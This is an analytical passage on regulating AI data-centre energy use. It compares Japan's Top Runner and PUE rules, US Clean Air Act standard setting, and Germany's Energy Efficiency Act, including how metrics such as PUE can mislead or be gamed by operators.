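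Extra weight raises fuel consumption, which partly defeats the purpose of the standard. It also makes a car more dangerous to people outside it. Earlier research found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises a car's chance of being involved in a death by 0.09 percentage points over its life. For 110 kilograms, the increase is about 0.02 points. Valuing a life at $9.3 million, Ito and Sallee put the cost at $2,026 for each car affected. If a tenth of the 5 million cars sold each year are affected, the loss is about $1 billion a year, from roughly 100 extra deaths over the lives of those cars. The estimate is rough, partly because the 10% is a share of models rather than of cars sold.

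### The cost of steps and the value of trading

An attribute-based standard works like a subsidy for the attribute. If it costs a company *λ* dollars per car to cut fuel use by one litre per 100 kilometres, a step that allows the car to burn *Δ* more litres per 100 kilometres is worth *λ* × *Δ*. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate *λ* at $1,162. At the new standard's 1,660-kilogram step, the target fell from 13.2 to 12.2 kilometres per litre, which allows another 0.62 litres per 100 kilometres. Making a car heavy enough to reach that step was therefore worth about $720 to its maker.

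The argument for varying the target is that a flat standard spreads the effort badly, because many small cars already meet it while large cars need expensive improvements. To compare the costs, Ito and Sallee followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012. In 2009 the government began offering buyers about $1,000 for any model that met the new standard, which gave manufacturers a reason to redesign cars one by one. Some models could qualify with a little more weight, while others needed better fuel economy. Ito and Sallee used the manufacturers' choices to estimate what each kind of change cost.

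The study then simulated three standards that all improved average fuel economy by about 10%.

| Simulated standard | Average cost per car | Cost relative to the weight-based standard |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-based, every car must comply | $1,843 | 1.00 |
| Flat, every car must comply | $3,590 | 1.95 |
| Flat, with credit trading | $731 | 0.40 |

Trading is cheapest because companies can make the least expensive improvements first, in any of their cars, and none gains by adding weight. Added weight accounted for about 30% of the cost of the weight-based standard. A second set of estimates, which allowed for pressure from the company-wide standard, roughly doubled the dollar figures but left the ranking unchanged.

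The actual Japanese rule's disadvantage relative to trading is probably smaller than the table suggests. The simulation requires every car to comply, whereas the real rule lets a company average across all the cars it sells, which already removes some of the waste.

Kellogg (2019), in *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty*, offers a different defence of attribute-based standards, based on regulators' uncertainty about what size of car people will want in ten years. If buyers turn to larger cars, a flat standard becomes harder to meet than intended, while an attribute-based one adjusts. Kellogg shows that an attribute-based standard can always do better on average than a flat one when demand is uncertain, provided that each extra unit of pollution does about the same harm. This is a good argument for letting the target vary somewhat with size, but not for copying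 the slope of the existing market. As Ito and Sallee point out, that slope would be ideal only if manufacturers could not change the attribute.

### Computers and the speed of progress

Computers were among the first products under Top Runner in the late 1990s. The original standard rated a computer by the electricity it drew while idle or asleep, divided by its theoretical calculating speed. According to government figures, this ratio fell by about 99% between 1997 and 2005, compared with an expected 83%.

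The 99% improvement is less impressive than it looks, because a computer that drew as much power as its predecessor but calculated a hundred times as fast would also achieve it. Chips were getting faster worldwide in those years, so the figure does not show how much the standard contributed. Theoretical speed is also a poor measure of useful work, which is why later server tests run standard workloads.

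Rapid progress is a problem for any standard based on the best product on sale. If energy per AI task kept falling tenfold a year, the typical task would need a ten-thousandth of the energy after four years. A target based on today's best system would then be useless unless officials had predicted most of the improvement. The formula's allowance for expected progress, which is a small adjustment for cars, would determine almost the whole standard.

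### The data-centre benchmark

Top Runner regulates manufacturers, while data-centre operators come under another part of the law, which applies to about 12,000 businesses that use energy equivalent to at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year. These businesses must aim to cut their energy use per unit of output by 1% a year. The government also sets benchmarks for particular industries, including steelmaking, hotels and pachinko halls, at the level that the best 10 to 20% of businesses reach, according to the agency's *Benchmark Indicator Results* (2026).

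The benchmark for data centres is a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.4 or lower by fiscal year 2030, averaged over all an operator's sites and weighted by their energy use. According to IIJ, a Japanese internet company that runs data centres, the benchmark dates from April 2022.

The threshold is low by AI standards. Uptime Institute's *Japan joins the push for data center regulation* (2025) converts 1,500 kilolitres to roughly 16,000 megawatt-hours a year, which is an average load of about 1.8 megawatts. But the benchmark covers only businesses that provide computing facilities or services to others, so data centres that companies run for their own use appear to be exempt.

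Until 2026 the benchmark also left out tenants who install their own servers in someone else's building. The agency now includes them because, according to *Measures under the Energy Conservation Act* (2025), tenants control the temperature settings and PUE depends partly on how heavily they use their equipment. This partly solves the problem of divided responsibility in colocation centres, although neither landlord nor tenant fully controls PUE.

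The benchmark does not cover the efficiency of the servers. Before setting it, METI commissioned a study that considered one measure for the building and another for the computing equipment, but only the building measure became a benchmark. The Green IT Promotion Council's *DPPE* (2012), an industry report, had already pointed out this gap. The agency is still studying how to measure the efficiency of computing. For now, operators choose their own measure of output for the 1% target, and the agency suggests proxies such as the number of servers or racks.

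In fiscal year 2024, which ended in March 2025, 12 of 60 operators met the benchmark, up from 9 of 60 the year before. The average PUE, weighted by energy use, rose from 1.602 to 1.614. If that average fell to 1.4, operators would use 13% less electricity for the same computing.

These results do not yet show the rest of the industry catching up with the leaders, but the deadline is still several years away. A construction boom can also temporarily raise the average PUE, because cooling and power equipment use a good deal of energy even when many racks are empty, and a new site often has a poor PUE until customers fill it. If an operator's efforts fall short, the government can offer advice or instruct it to write an improvement plan. The government also publishes the names of operators that meet the benchmark.

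### The stricter rule for new sites

Since April 2026 the law has also set a limit for individual sites. Data centres completed from April 2029 must have a PUE of 1.3 or lower. As with the benchmark, the rule covers operators whose data-centre business uses at least 1,500 kilolitres a year.

The agency chose the limit of 1.3 after surveying the industry. Sites built since fiscal 2020 were designed for an average PUE of 1.28. Measured PUEs at sites built since fiscal 2014 ranged from 1.32 to 1.60 and averaged 1.47. The limit is slightly looser than the average recent design but stricter than the best measured result in the survey. A site that cut its PUE from 1.47 to 1.3 would use about 12% less electricity.

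The agency also used the survey to set the timetable. A data centre takes an average of three years from design to completion, so the agency allowed about four years before the rule starts. It then gives each site two years to fill up, because recent sites had about 80% of their floor space in use by the third year. A centre that opens in September 2029 has to meet the limit from the fiscal year that begins in April 2032.

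If a site misses the limit, the government tells the operator to submit a plan for meeting it. If the operator refuses, the government can publish the refusal, issue a formal order, and fine the operator for disobeying that order. Unlike the old CAFE fine, this one does not grow with the shortfall, and an operator that keeps submitting and carrying out plans may never pay anything. The government can also fine operators for false or missing reports.

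The agency allows several exceptions:

- Buildings converted from another use, because their structure limits what engineers can do.
- New buildings that share a power connection with a data centre completed before April 2029, because developers fix the specifications of a large campus early.
- Sites with a design PUE of 1.28 or lower that miss the limit only because their equipment is underused. The government does not demand a plan from these operators.

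The exceptions have sensible reasons but leave room for avoidance. A developer could finish one building before the deadline and connect later ones to the same power supply. The exception for underused sites also depends on a design figure that may prove optimistic. Disclosure may help, because by 31 March 2027 operators must start publishing the PUE of sites built since fiscal 2025, although they may give a range instead of the exact value.

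The agency says the rule is meant to make room for as many data centres as possible while electricity demand grows. The rule is not intended to reduce total electricity use.

### If AI sites had their own limit

Japan's PUE limits are the same for every kind of data centre. Operators must now report each site's main use as cloud computing, AI, enterprise computing or other, and they may choose more than one. If the limit depended on this answer, companies would have a reason to change what they report.

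Suppose the government set a limit of 1.3 for ordinary sites and 1.4 for "high-density" sites, meaning those with at least 20 kilowatts per rack. An operator with a PUE of 1.38 and an average of 18 kilowatts per rack could comply by moving the same servers into a tenth fewer racks. This would save no electricity, but it would probably cost much less than a new cooling system. A lenient class for AI could be even easier to enter if operators only had to install some AI servers to qualify. Operators would need to do far less than Japanese carmakers, which added 110 kilograms to a car to reach a more lenient class. Ito and Sallee's theory implies that the easier an attribute is to change, the less a limit should depend on it.

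Uniform limits are more expensive to meet in warm places, because cooling a data centre takes more energy in subtropical Okinawa than in chilly Hokkaido. The 1.4 benchmark reduces this problem by letting an operator average across its sites. The 1.3 rule applies to each new site separately, with no averaging or trading, which makes it similar to the most expensive of the three simulated car standards. The extra expense should be smaller than it was for cars, since developers of new sites can choose the location and the design. Credits for beating the limit would reduce it further without creating classes that developers could exploit.

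### The limits of following the leader

Because the standard is based on products already on the market, the government doesn't have to decide how much energy use is too much. American air-pollution law bases some limits on the best-performing plants for much the same reason. This method shows what is technically possible, but not whether the resulting total energy use or pollution is acceptable.

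The method also needs products that do the same job. Two cars of similar weight roughly do, and PUE allows comparisons between very different data centres because it ignores what the computers are doing. Energy per token would work less well because the most efficient model would often be a small one that gives poor answers. Regulators would have to group models by ability, and developers would then have a reason to get theirs into a group with a lenient standard.

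Top Runner can help or hurt the company that sells the most efficient product. The company gains when its rivals have to spend money to catch up. But its success also raises the target for its other models in the same class, so it may prefer to hold back a breakthrough until the government has finished its survey. In AI, the most efficient service might run on chips that its owner does not sell, and a standard based on that service could shut out competitors that cannot copy it. Basing the standard on the best 10 to 20% of operators, as the data-centre benchmark does, makes it less dependent on any one company but also less demanding.

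## Air-quality standards and the meaning of too much

The US Clean Air Act requires the EPA to decide how much of a pollutant is too much, a question that Japan's Top Runner method avoids. Since 1970 the agency has set limits for six common pollutants, including lead and fine particles, and courts have repeatedly upheld them. It bases these limits on studies that link a dose of pollution to illness or death. Supporters of a legal limit on AI's electricity use can cite this record to show that a government can choose such a number and defend it, but electricity use has no comparable dose from which to derive a limit.

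### How the EPA sets a standard

A national air-quality standard limits the concentration of a pollutant in outdoor air. It applies to the air over a town or county, not to any one factory, so it restricts the combined effect of every source nearby. The procedure has four steps, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules:

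1. The EPA lists a pollutant and reviews the latest research on its effects.
2. An independent panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, recommends whether to set or change a standard.
3. The head of the agency, the Administrator, proposes a number, takes public comments and issues the final rule. An Administrator who departs from the committee's advice in any important respect has to explain why.
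4. The EPA repeats the review at least every five years.

In the Clean Air Act, Congress told the EPA Administrator to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". "Requisite" means sufficient but no more than necessary. The margin allows for inconclusive evidence and for hazards that researchers have not yet found, but the act does not require zero risk, according to the EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024).

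Each standard also needs a rule for measuring compliance. For fine particles, the average over three years must not exceed 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). A town that records 8.6, 9.5 and 8.8 over three years passes, because its average rounds to 9.0. States must write plans to clean up areas that fail, and they decide which factories, power stations or vehicles must cut emissions.

### Why cost may not count

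In 1997 the EPA set its first annual limit for fine particles, at 15 µg/m³, and tightened its limit for ozone. Trucking companies, other businesses and three states sued. They argued that the agency should have considered cost, and that Congress had unconstitutionally given it the power to make law because the Clean Air Act didn't specify how to decide how strict the limits should be. An appeals court accepted the second argument and complained that the EPA had not explained "how much is too much". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected both arguments.

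Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the main opinion, pointed out that Congress had explicitly told the EPA to consider cost in many other parts of the act, but mentioned only health in the part on air-quality standards. The challengers replied that expensive rules can damage health by closing industries and impoverishing workers. Scalia accepted this, but found that Congress had dealt with the problem elsewhere. States can weigh cost when they choose which sources to control, and where controls are hard to achieve, the EPA can set a deadline as late as ten years after it designates an area as failing the standard.

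On the constitutional question, Scalia wrote that the Court had never required Congress to specify how much of a harm is too much. It had once upheld a law that let officials recover "excess profits" from wartime contractors but did not define "excess." His reasoning applied even though ozone and fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero.

Justice Stephen Breyer's separate opinion better explains how an official can allow some pollution without considering cost. People call football equipment safe even though it carries a risk they would not accept in drinking water. An Administrator can consider how severe a harm is, how many people suffer it, how certain the evidence is, and what risks the public ordinarily tolerates. Breyer added that pre-industrial society was not very healthy, so a standard that forced a return to the Stone Age would not protect health.

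Critics still think the rule is irrational. After the ruling, Resources, the magazine of the think tank Resources for the Future, asked how disproportionate a burden society would bear for its faith that clean air is priceless. The rule also makes it hard to justify any limit above zero. If every reduction in a pollutant does some good, health alone gives no reason to stop, and the law forbids officials from considering cost, the most obvious reason to do so. Breyer's list names factors for officials to consider, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be.

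### Lead: from a safe level to an acceptable loss

The EPA set a standard for lead only after an environmental group won a lawsuit that forced it to list the pollutant. In 1978 the agency worked backwards from a child's blood to the air:

1. It took 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as the highest safe level for a child.
2. Because children's levels vary, it aimed for an average of 15, which would keep 99.5% of them below 30.
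3. It estimated that sources other than air, such as food, accounted for 12 of the 15, which left 3 for lead in the air.
4. It estimated that each µg/m³ of lead in the air added about 2 micrograms per decilitre to a child's blood. The limit was therefore 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 µg/m³.

A modest change to one estimate would have changed the limit substantially. If the other sources had accounted for 13.5 micrograms instead of 12, the same arithmetic would have given a limit of 0.75 µg/m³. The lead industry sued, and in 1980 the D.C. Circuit upheld the standard and ruled that cost was irrelevant to setting it, 21 years before *Whitman*.

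By 2008 researchers had found lower IQ scores in children with less than 10 micrograms per decilitre in their blood, and they could not identify any safe level. The EPA could no longer start from one, so it had to decide how much harm to allow. For children living where the air just met the standard, it estimated:

**average IQ loss = lead in air × blood lead added per unit of air lead × IQ points lost per unit of blood lead**

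The EPA now assumed that each µg/m³ of lead in the air added 7 micrograms per decilitre to the lead in a child's blood, and that each microgram per decilitre lowered the child's IQ by 1.75 points. The Administrator judged that the average loss should not exceed about 2 points. The EPA set the limit at 0.15 µg/m³, a tenth of the old one, which gives a loss of 0.15 × 7 × 1.75, or about 1.8 points. At 0.2 µg/m³, the highest limit its scientific advisers had supported, the loss would have been about 2.5 points.

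Research could estimate how the loss rose with concentration, but no study could show that a loss of two points was acceptable and a loss of three was not. The Administrator had to decide how much loss to accept. An Administrator who would accept only one point would have needed a limit of about 0.08 µg/m³.

### Fine particles: 15, 12 and 9

Fine particles are no more than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. They come from engines, power stations, fires and chemical reactions between gases in the air. Researchers compare death and illness rates among people who breathe different amounts, and have found health effects at lower and lower concentrations.

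| Year | Annual limit (µg/m³) | The EPA's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 15 | Just below the average concentrations in the studies with the clearest effects |
| 2006 | 15, unchanged | Evidence for a lower limit too uncertain, a reason that a court found inadequate in 2009 |
| 2012 | 12 | Somewhat below the lowest average concentration in the key studies |
| 2020 | 12, unchanged | Below 13.5, the mean of the studies' average concentrations |
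| 2024 | 9 | Somewhat below 9.3, the lowest average concentration in the key studies |

The 2020 and 2024 decisions came from different presidents' appointees, who relied on partly different evidence and treated the older studies differently. In 2020 the Administrator averaged across the studies because he was wary of relying too much on any one. In 2024 his successor gave most weight to the study with the cleanest air and to research that combined monitor readings with computer models. The advisory committee's membership had also changed. The earlier committee split in 2020, but members of the later one all agreed that 12 was too high. Most wanted a limit between 8 and 10, and the rest wanted 10 to 11. One of the two people who served on both committees had supported 12 the first time and changed their mind after seeing the newer studies.

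Industry groups argued that the EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10 rather than 9. States judge compliance at the monitor with the dirtiest air, while the studies report averages over wider areas. The EPA had found that a limit 15 to 18% above a study's average would generally keep people's exposure below that average. For the study with an average of 9.3, that means a limit of 10.7 to 11.0. The Administrator chose 9 so that even people in the most polluted places would breathe cleaner air than the people in that study. The choice between 9 and 11 therefore depended partly on whom to protect, which is both a moral and a scientific question.

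This method sets the limit near the lowest concentrations for which there is evidence, so the limit falls as cleaner air lets researchers study people exposed to less pollution. Other authorities have chosen different levels. The World Health Organization has recommended 5 µg/m³ since 2021, while the European Union will require 10 µg/m³ from 2030.

In November 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down its own limit of 9. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes this as a way to avoid the public rulemaking that a repeal would normally require. The court upheld the limit on 26 June 2026. It ruled that the EPA can revise a standard between five-yearly reviews without reassessing all the research, and that the ban on considering cost applies to such revisions too.

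The judges asked only whether the Administrator had considered the relevant factors and explained his choice of 9, and they accepted that the evidence might also support other numbers. A court can thus find a limit reasonable without deciding that it is the right one, and a later Administrator with a good explanation might lawfully choose another.

On 28 August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026), over 84% of particle emissions now come from sources such as wildfires, construction and road dust, which states find very hard to control. This is a serious practical objection, but under existing rulings the EPA can consider it only when enforcing a standard, not when setting one.

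Enforcement has barely begun. In July a federal court in California ordered the EPA to identify, by 6 February 2027, the areas that exceed the limit, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). That date is a year after the legal deadline. In mid-November the limit of 9 was still law, but the EPA had not named those areas. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supports the standard, counts about 75 million people living in counties above the limit in its *Breathing the Consequences*.

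### Cleaner air and its benefits

American air has become much cleaner. Combined emissions of six key pollutants have fallen by 78% since 1970, according to EPA figures cited by the American Lung Association. Fine-particle pollution fell by 46% between 2000 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), although smoke from Canadian wildfires has recently pushed it up again. Lead in the air fell by about 98% between 1980 and 2014. The typical young child had about 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in the late 1970s and has less than 1 today.

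The air-quality standards explain only part of the fall in pollution. Most of the fall in lead came from separate EPA rules that took it out of gasoline. Cleaner engines, the replacement of coal by gas and the cap on sulphur dioxide all reduced fine particles. A national standard has no effect until somebody limits emissions from the sources, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the rules that carry it out.

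The evidence that cleaner air lengthens lives is strong. *Fine-Particulate Air Pollution and Life Expectancy in the United States* (Pope, Ezzati and Dockery, 2009) compared 51 metropolitan areas between about 1980 and 2000. Each drop of 10 µg/m³ in fine-particulate pollution was associated with a gain of about 0.6 years in life expectancy, after adjustment for income, smoking and other differences. Cleaner air accounted for up to 15% of the total gain of 2.7 years. Other differences between the cities could still have affected the result, but it agrees with the results of studies that followed individuals.

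Some economists have estimated the effects of the regulation itself by comparing counties that exceeded a limit, and so had to clean up, with counties that met it. *Every Breath You Take, Every Dollar You'll Make* (Isen, Rossin-Slater and Walker, 2017) found that people born in the regulated counties just after the 1970 act took effect earned about 1% more at age 30 than they otherwise would have. *The Clean Air Act of 1970 and Adult Mortality* (Chay, Dobkin and Greenstone, 2003) found that the same regulation greatly reduced pollution but had little visible effect on adult deaths. That study covered only the first years, though, and many benefits may take longer to appear.

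So far there are only forecasts of the effects of the limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre. The EPA's *Final Rule to Strengthen the National Air Quality Health Standard* (2024) predicted up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and as much as $46 billion in net benefits in 2032. The agency was allowed to calculate these benefits, but it could not consider costs when choosing the limit.

### Limits from the best-performing plants

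For more toxic substances, such as mercury and benzene, Congress first tried limits based on harm and then largely gave up on them. The 1970 act told the EPA to identify hazardous air pollutants and set limits with an "ample" margin of safety. Many of these substances cause cancer and have no known safe level, so the act, read literally, seemed to require zero emissions. Over the next 20 years, the EPA regulated only seven.

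In 1990 Congress listed 189 air pollutants itself and told the EPA to base emission limits on what plants already in operation had achieved. In an industry with at least 30 plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average emissions of the cleanest 12%. In a smaller industry, the EPA uses the cleanest five plants instead. New plants have to match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA does not consider cost when setting these minimum requirements, but it must do so before setting stricter ones.

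Suppose an industry has 50 plants, and the cleanest six emit 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. A limit set at their average, 3 grams, would require two of these six plants to improve. In practice the EPA sets a somewhat looser limit, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day.

The 12% rule, like the benchmark Japan takes from its best data-centre operators, requires comparable measurements but no study of how much harm each gram of pollutant does. The limit will be lax if the whole industry is dirty, and the rule may force companies to spend money for little benefit if the whole industry is clean.

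Congress partly allowed for this by requiring the EPA to check eight years later whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The agency generally accepts an added lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person. The 12% rule therefore postpones the judgement about "too much" and makes it less urgent, but the EPA still has to make it.

A regulator could fairly easily apply the same rule to data centres by using PUE, since many operators already have figures for it, but this would not limit the data centres' total electricity use.

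### Whether electricity use is a harm

People breathe fine particles, so researchers can compare the dose with the death rate. A data centre's electricity use harms people only through how companies generate and deliver the power, so the harm varies with the source, place and hour.

A limit in megawatt-hours would apply equally to data centres with very different emissions. A 100-megawatt site running constantly uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If the power comes from coal, which emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the site causes almost 900,000 tonnes of emissions. Gas emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which would bring the total down to about 350,000 tonnes. New wind or nuclear plants would emit almost nothing while running.

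Place matters because more people breathe the particles from a power station near a city than from one in a desert, and because only some grids have spare capacity. Time of day matters because 100 megawatts may be easy to supply at three in the morning but cause a shortage on a hot evening.

Regulators can set a limit on something that causes harm indirectly. The EPA limits lead in the air, which also harms children through a chain of steps. Its estimate of one step, the rise in blood lead in micrograms per decilitre for each microgram of lead per cubic metre of air, went from 2 in 1978 to 7 in 2008. But that ratio was always positive, whereas the emissions from a megawatt-hour can be close to zero, and a data centre can change them by paying for a different power plant. No single figure for emissions per megawatt-hour would be right for every site, or for one site over many years.

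### "Compared to what?"

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any restriction on AI's energy use. Its *How To Productively Worry About AI Energy Use* advises anyone who thinks AI uses too much energy to ask "Compared to what?" A chatbot may need 15 times as much energy as a web search, by the early estimate R Street uses, but the user often gets an answer sooner. Training a model to spot weeds takes a lot of electricity, but the finished model can save energy and pesticide on the farm. R Street's *Artificial Intelligence, Energy and the Economy* argues more generally that the fair comparison is with the energy people would need to get the same results without AI, if they could get them at all.

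This is a good argument against treating all of AI's electricity as waste. It would be hard to build into a rule, because nobody can observe what people would have done without AI, and companies would have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison. Many uses of AI don't replace another activity. R Street itself expects more efficient AI to increase total energy use because of the rebound effect.

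Pollution law also doesn't excuse harm to neighbours just because a product is useful. A cement works has to meet its emission limits even if the cement is used to build hospitals. States can consider the value of an industry when they decide who should cut emissions, but the air-quality standard stays the same.

R Street also warns that prescriptive rules go out of date quickly. Air-quality law addresses this by requiring a review every five years, but the EPA left the 1978 lead limit in place for 30 years. Even reviews done on time would be too slow for a limit on energy per AI task, because that energy is falling so fast.

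R Street's conclusion is narrower than its question. R Street argues that the concern should be pollution from power generation in general, because AI is no dirtier than other uses of electricity. It also concedes that clusters of data centres, such as the one in Northern Virginia, threaten to overwhelm local grids. Both points are compatible with direct limits on pollution and grid strain.

### Limits on emissions, grid strain and water

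Emissions are the easiest of these harms to limit, because the law already limits them. Power stations need permits for their pollution, and so does a data centre that generates its own electricity. In 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, issued an air permit for 15 gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. Where a binding cap covers all the power stations in a region, as the sulphur dioxide cap was designed to do, extra demand from data centres raises the price of allowances but not the total emissions. A further limit on electricity use would then not reduce that pollutant.

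Grid strain has a more definite limit than fine-particle pollution does. A substation that can deliver 300 megawatts and already supplies 240 at its busiest hour has 60 left, and engineers can measure all three numbers. Planning for a whole region involves more judgement. American grid planners commonly aim for enough power stations to limit shortages to one day in ten years, a convention that, like the two IQ points, is a decision about acceptable risk.

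Limits meant to protect the grid can also apply only when it is under strain. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator require new sites of 75 megawatts or more to cut their demand or switch to backup power during an emergency. At other times, these sites can use as much power as their connection allows.

Water use also needs a local limit, set in litres taken from a particular river or aquifer, with less allowed in a dry season. Regulators can base it on the flow that fish and other users need. A limit on electricity, or pressure to lower PUE, could increase water use, because many data centres save power by evaporating water to cool their equipment.

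A cap on electricity is therefore easiest to defend where it closely tracks one of these harms, as a limit in megawatts does on a crowded grid. An annual limit in megawatt-hours tracks them poorly, because a site could exceed it by using clean power when demand is low, or comply with it while drawing its full load on the evening when the grid is most strained.

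## Germany's data-centre efficiency limit and US building performance standards

Germany and more than a dozen American states and cities set efficiency limits that each building must meet on its own, whereas CAFE and Japan's data-centre benchmark let a company offset a poor product or site with a good one. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act (Energieeffizienzgesetz), in force since 18 November 2023, limits the PUE of each data centre. The American rules, known as building performance standards, mostly limit energy use or emissions per square foot. A half-empty data centre does badly on PUE but well on the per-square-foot measures, and neither approach accounts for how much computing it does.

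### What the German act requires

The act covers data centres with a connected load of at least 300 kilowatts, about the demand of 30 AI servers, and exempts network nodes. The limits depend on when a site opened:

- Sites that opened before 1 July 2026 need a PUE of 1.5 or lower from 1 July 2027, and 1.3 or lower from 1 July 2030.
- Sites that open on or after 1 July 2026 have two years to reach 1.2.

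Operators must meet these limits as annual averages. If the computing equipment draws 10 megawatts, a limit of 1.5 allows up to 5 megawatts for cooling and other overhead, and a limit of 1.2 allows up to 2. No operator has had to meet a limit yet, because the earliest deadlines are July 2027 for existing sites and July 2028 for new ones.

Germany already had a carbon price when it passed the act. According to a 2023 committee report of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, direct rules were added because the carbon price alone did not get many companies to make the efficiency improvements available to them. Defenders of CAFE similarly argue that car buyers undervalue future fuel savings.

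New data centres must also reuse a share of their energy as heat. The share is 10% for sites that open from July 2026, 15% from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. At the highest rate, a site that draws 12 megawatts on average would have to reuse 2.4 megawatts, usually by piping warm water to a district heating network. The reused heat can replace gas or coal that would otherwise heat homes, though it saves no electricity at the data centre. Heating networks often need hotter water than servers produce, so operators may have to install heat pumps, whose electricity use would raise the PUE. The act excludes that electricity from the PUE calculation, so that reusing heat does not put an operator in breach of the PUE limit.

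Operators must also match half of their electricity use with renewable electricity, and all of it from January 2027. The matching is done only in the accounts, so a data centre can buy enough wind power over a year to cover its consumption and still run on coal power on a windless night.

The fine for missing the PUE limit or the heat quota is at most €100,000. A site with 10 megawatts of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.4 would use one megawatt more than a limit of 1.3 allows. Over a year, that is 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost €1.3 million at €150 per megawatt-hour. An operator that already accepts that cost is unlikely to change its cooling system to avoid a €100,000 fine. Germany's general law on administrative offences allows a higher fine if the offender gained more than the maximum by breaking the rule, so an operator that saved millions by not replacing its cooling could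 owe more. But the authorities would have to calculate that gain case by case.

The act also sets a national goal of cutting final energy use to 1,867 TWh by 2030. It gives data centres no share of that total, so a data centre with a low enough PUE can use any amount of electricity.

### Why better servers can worsen the score

PUE is a ratio, so it can rise when energy use falls. If a site's computing equipment, the IT load, draws 10 megawatts and its overhead draws 3, the total is 13 megawatts and the PUE is 1.3. Suppose the operator then installs servers that do the same work with 8 megawatts. They give off less heat, so the overhead falls to 2.8 megawatts. The site now draws 10.8 megawatts, 17% less than before, but its PUE has risen to 1.35.

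In July 2030, the site with the old servers would meet the act's limit of 1.3, but the site with the new servers would exceed it.

This happens because part of the overhead doesn't depend on how hard the servers work. Transformers lose some energy whenever they are on, and pumps, lighting and ventilation have minimum settings. In the example, the overhead is a fixed 2 megawatts plus a tenth of the IT load, which gives:

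**PUE = 1.1 + 2 ÷ IT load in megawatts**

| IT load (MW) | Overhead (MW) | Total (MW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 24.0 | 1.20 |

Without changing the building, the operator could reach 1.2 only by doubling the original IT load to 20 megawatts, which would raise total consumption by 85%.

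Under the same formula, new sites score badly because they are not yet full. A data centre with room for 10 megawatts of servers that is only a fifth full has a PUE of 2.1, even if its cooling system is excellent. A colocation operator cannot make tenants arrive sooner or use their equipment more heavily.

PUE also depends on which equipment counts as IT. The fans inside servers count as part of the IT load, while the fans in the building's cooling system count as overhead. If an operator lets the room get warmer, the cooling system works less and the server fans spin faster. If this cuts overhead at the 13-megawatt site by 0.5 megawatts but makes the server fans use an extra 0.7, the site draws 13.2 megawatts, yet its PUE improves from 1.30 to 1.23. Liquid cooling, which many AI servers use, has the reverse effect. It removes most of the server fans, which saves electricity but also shrinks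 the IT load that the total is divided by.

A site's PUE also depends on where the operator measures IT load. The European standard that defines PUE for the act allows several measuring points, from the output of the backup power system to the server itself. A meter at the backup system counts losses in the cables and transformers after it as IT load. If those losses are 0.2 megawatts, moving the meter from the server to the backup system is enough to lower the 13-megawatt site's PUE from 1.3 to 1.27 (13 ÷ 10.2).

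As in Japan, a single national limit costs more to meet in warmer regions, such as the Rhine valley, but Germany's climate varies much less than Japan's. An annual average also does not show how much power a site draws on a hot afternoon, when its overhead is highest and the grid may have little spare capacity.

PUE is still useful despite these faults. For a given building with a steady load, a lower PUE means less waste, and a site that scores 1.8 every year when full almost certainly has a poor cooling system. The faults matter more as the limit gets closer to 1.0, because differences in occupancy and measurement can then affect PUE more than the differences in efficiency that the limit is meant to detect.

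### Design PUE and measured PUE

One way to address the occupancy problem is to regulate a data centre's design PUE, which engineers calculate from equipment specifications, an assumed load and typical local weather. Officials can check this figure before construction, and it does not change if tenants are slow to arrive. An operator who builds an efficient site therefore does not risk breaking the law because a hall is empty.

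A design limit is weak because no data centre has to meet it in operation. Designers can assume that the building is full and that every pump and valve works as intended. The limit also gives operators no reason to fix a badly adjusted cooling system after opening. Laboratory fuel-economy tests also overstate efficiency, but they are run on a real car.

In the Japanese survey, the average design PUE was 1.28 and the average measured PUE was 1.47, which suggests that the gap can be large. The measured sites include older buildings, so only part of the difference comes from optimistic design estimates.

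Japan combines the two measures by exempting well-designed but underused sites from its limit on measured PUE. Another option is to test each new building at a quarter, half and full load, with portable heaters in place of servers. Engineers already run such tests before many data centres open. The results would show how the building performs at each load, so a regulator could hold a half-empty site to a limit set for half-empty sites.

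### How the government loosened the limits

Oder (2026) recalls in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that the coalition that wrote the 2023 act gave data centres their own chapter, although they hardly figured in public debate. By 2025 they had become central to Germany's economic plans. That November, a new government announced it would cut the act back to what the EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive requires, with special attention to data centres. The same month, the European Commission opened proceedings against every member state except Czechia for not fully putting the directive into national law. LobbyControl, a German group that tracks corporate influence on politics, records both events in a timeline of lobbying on the act.

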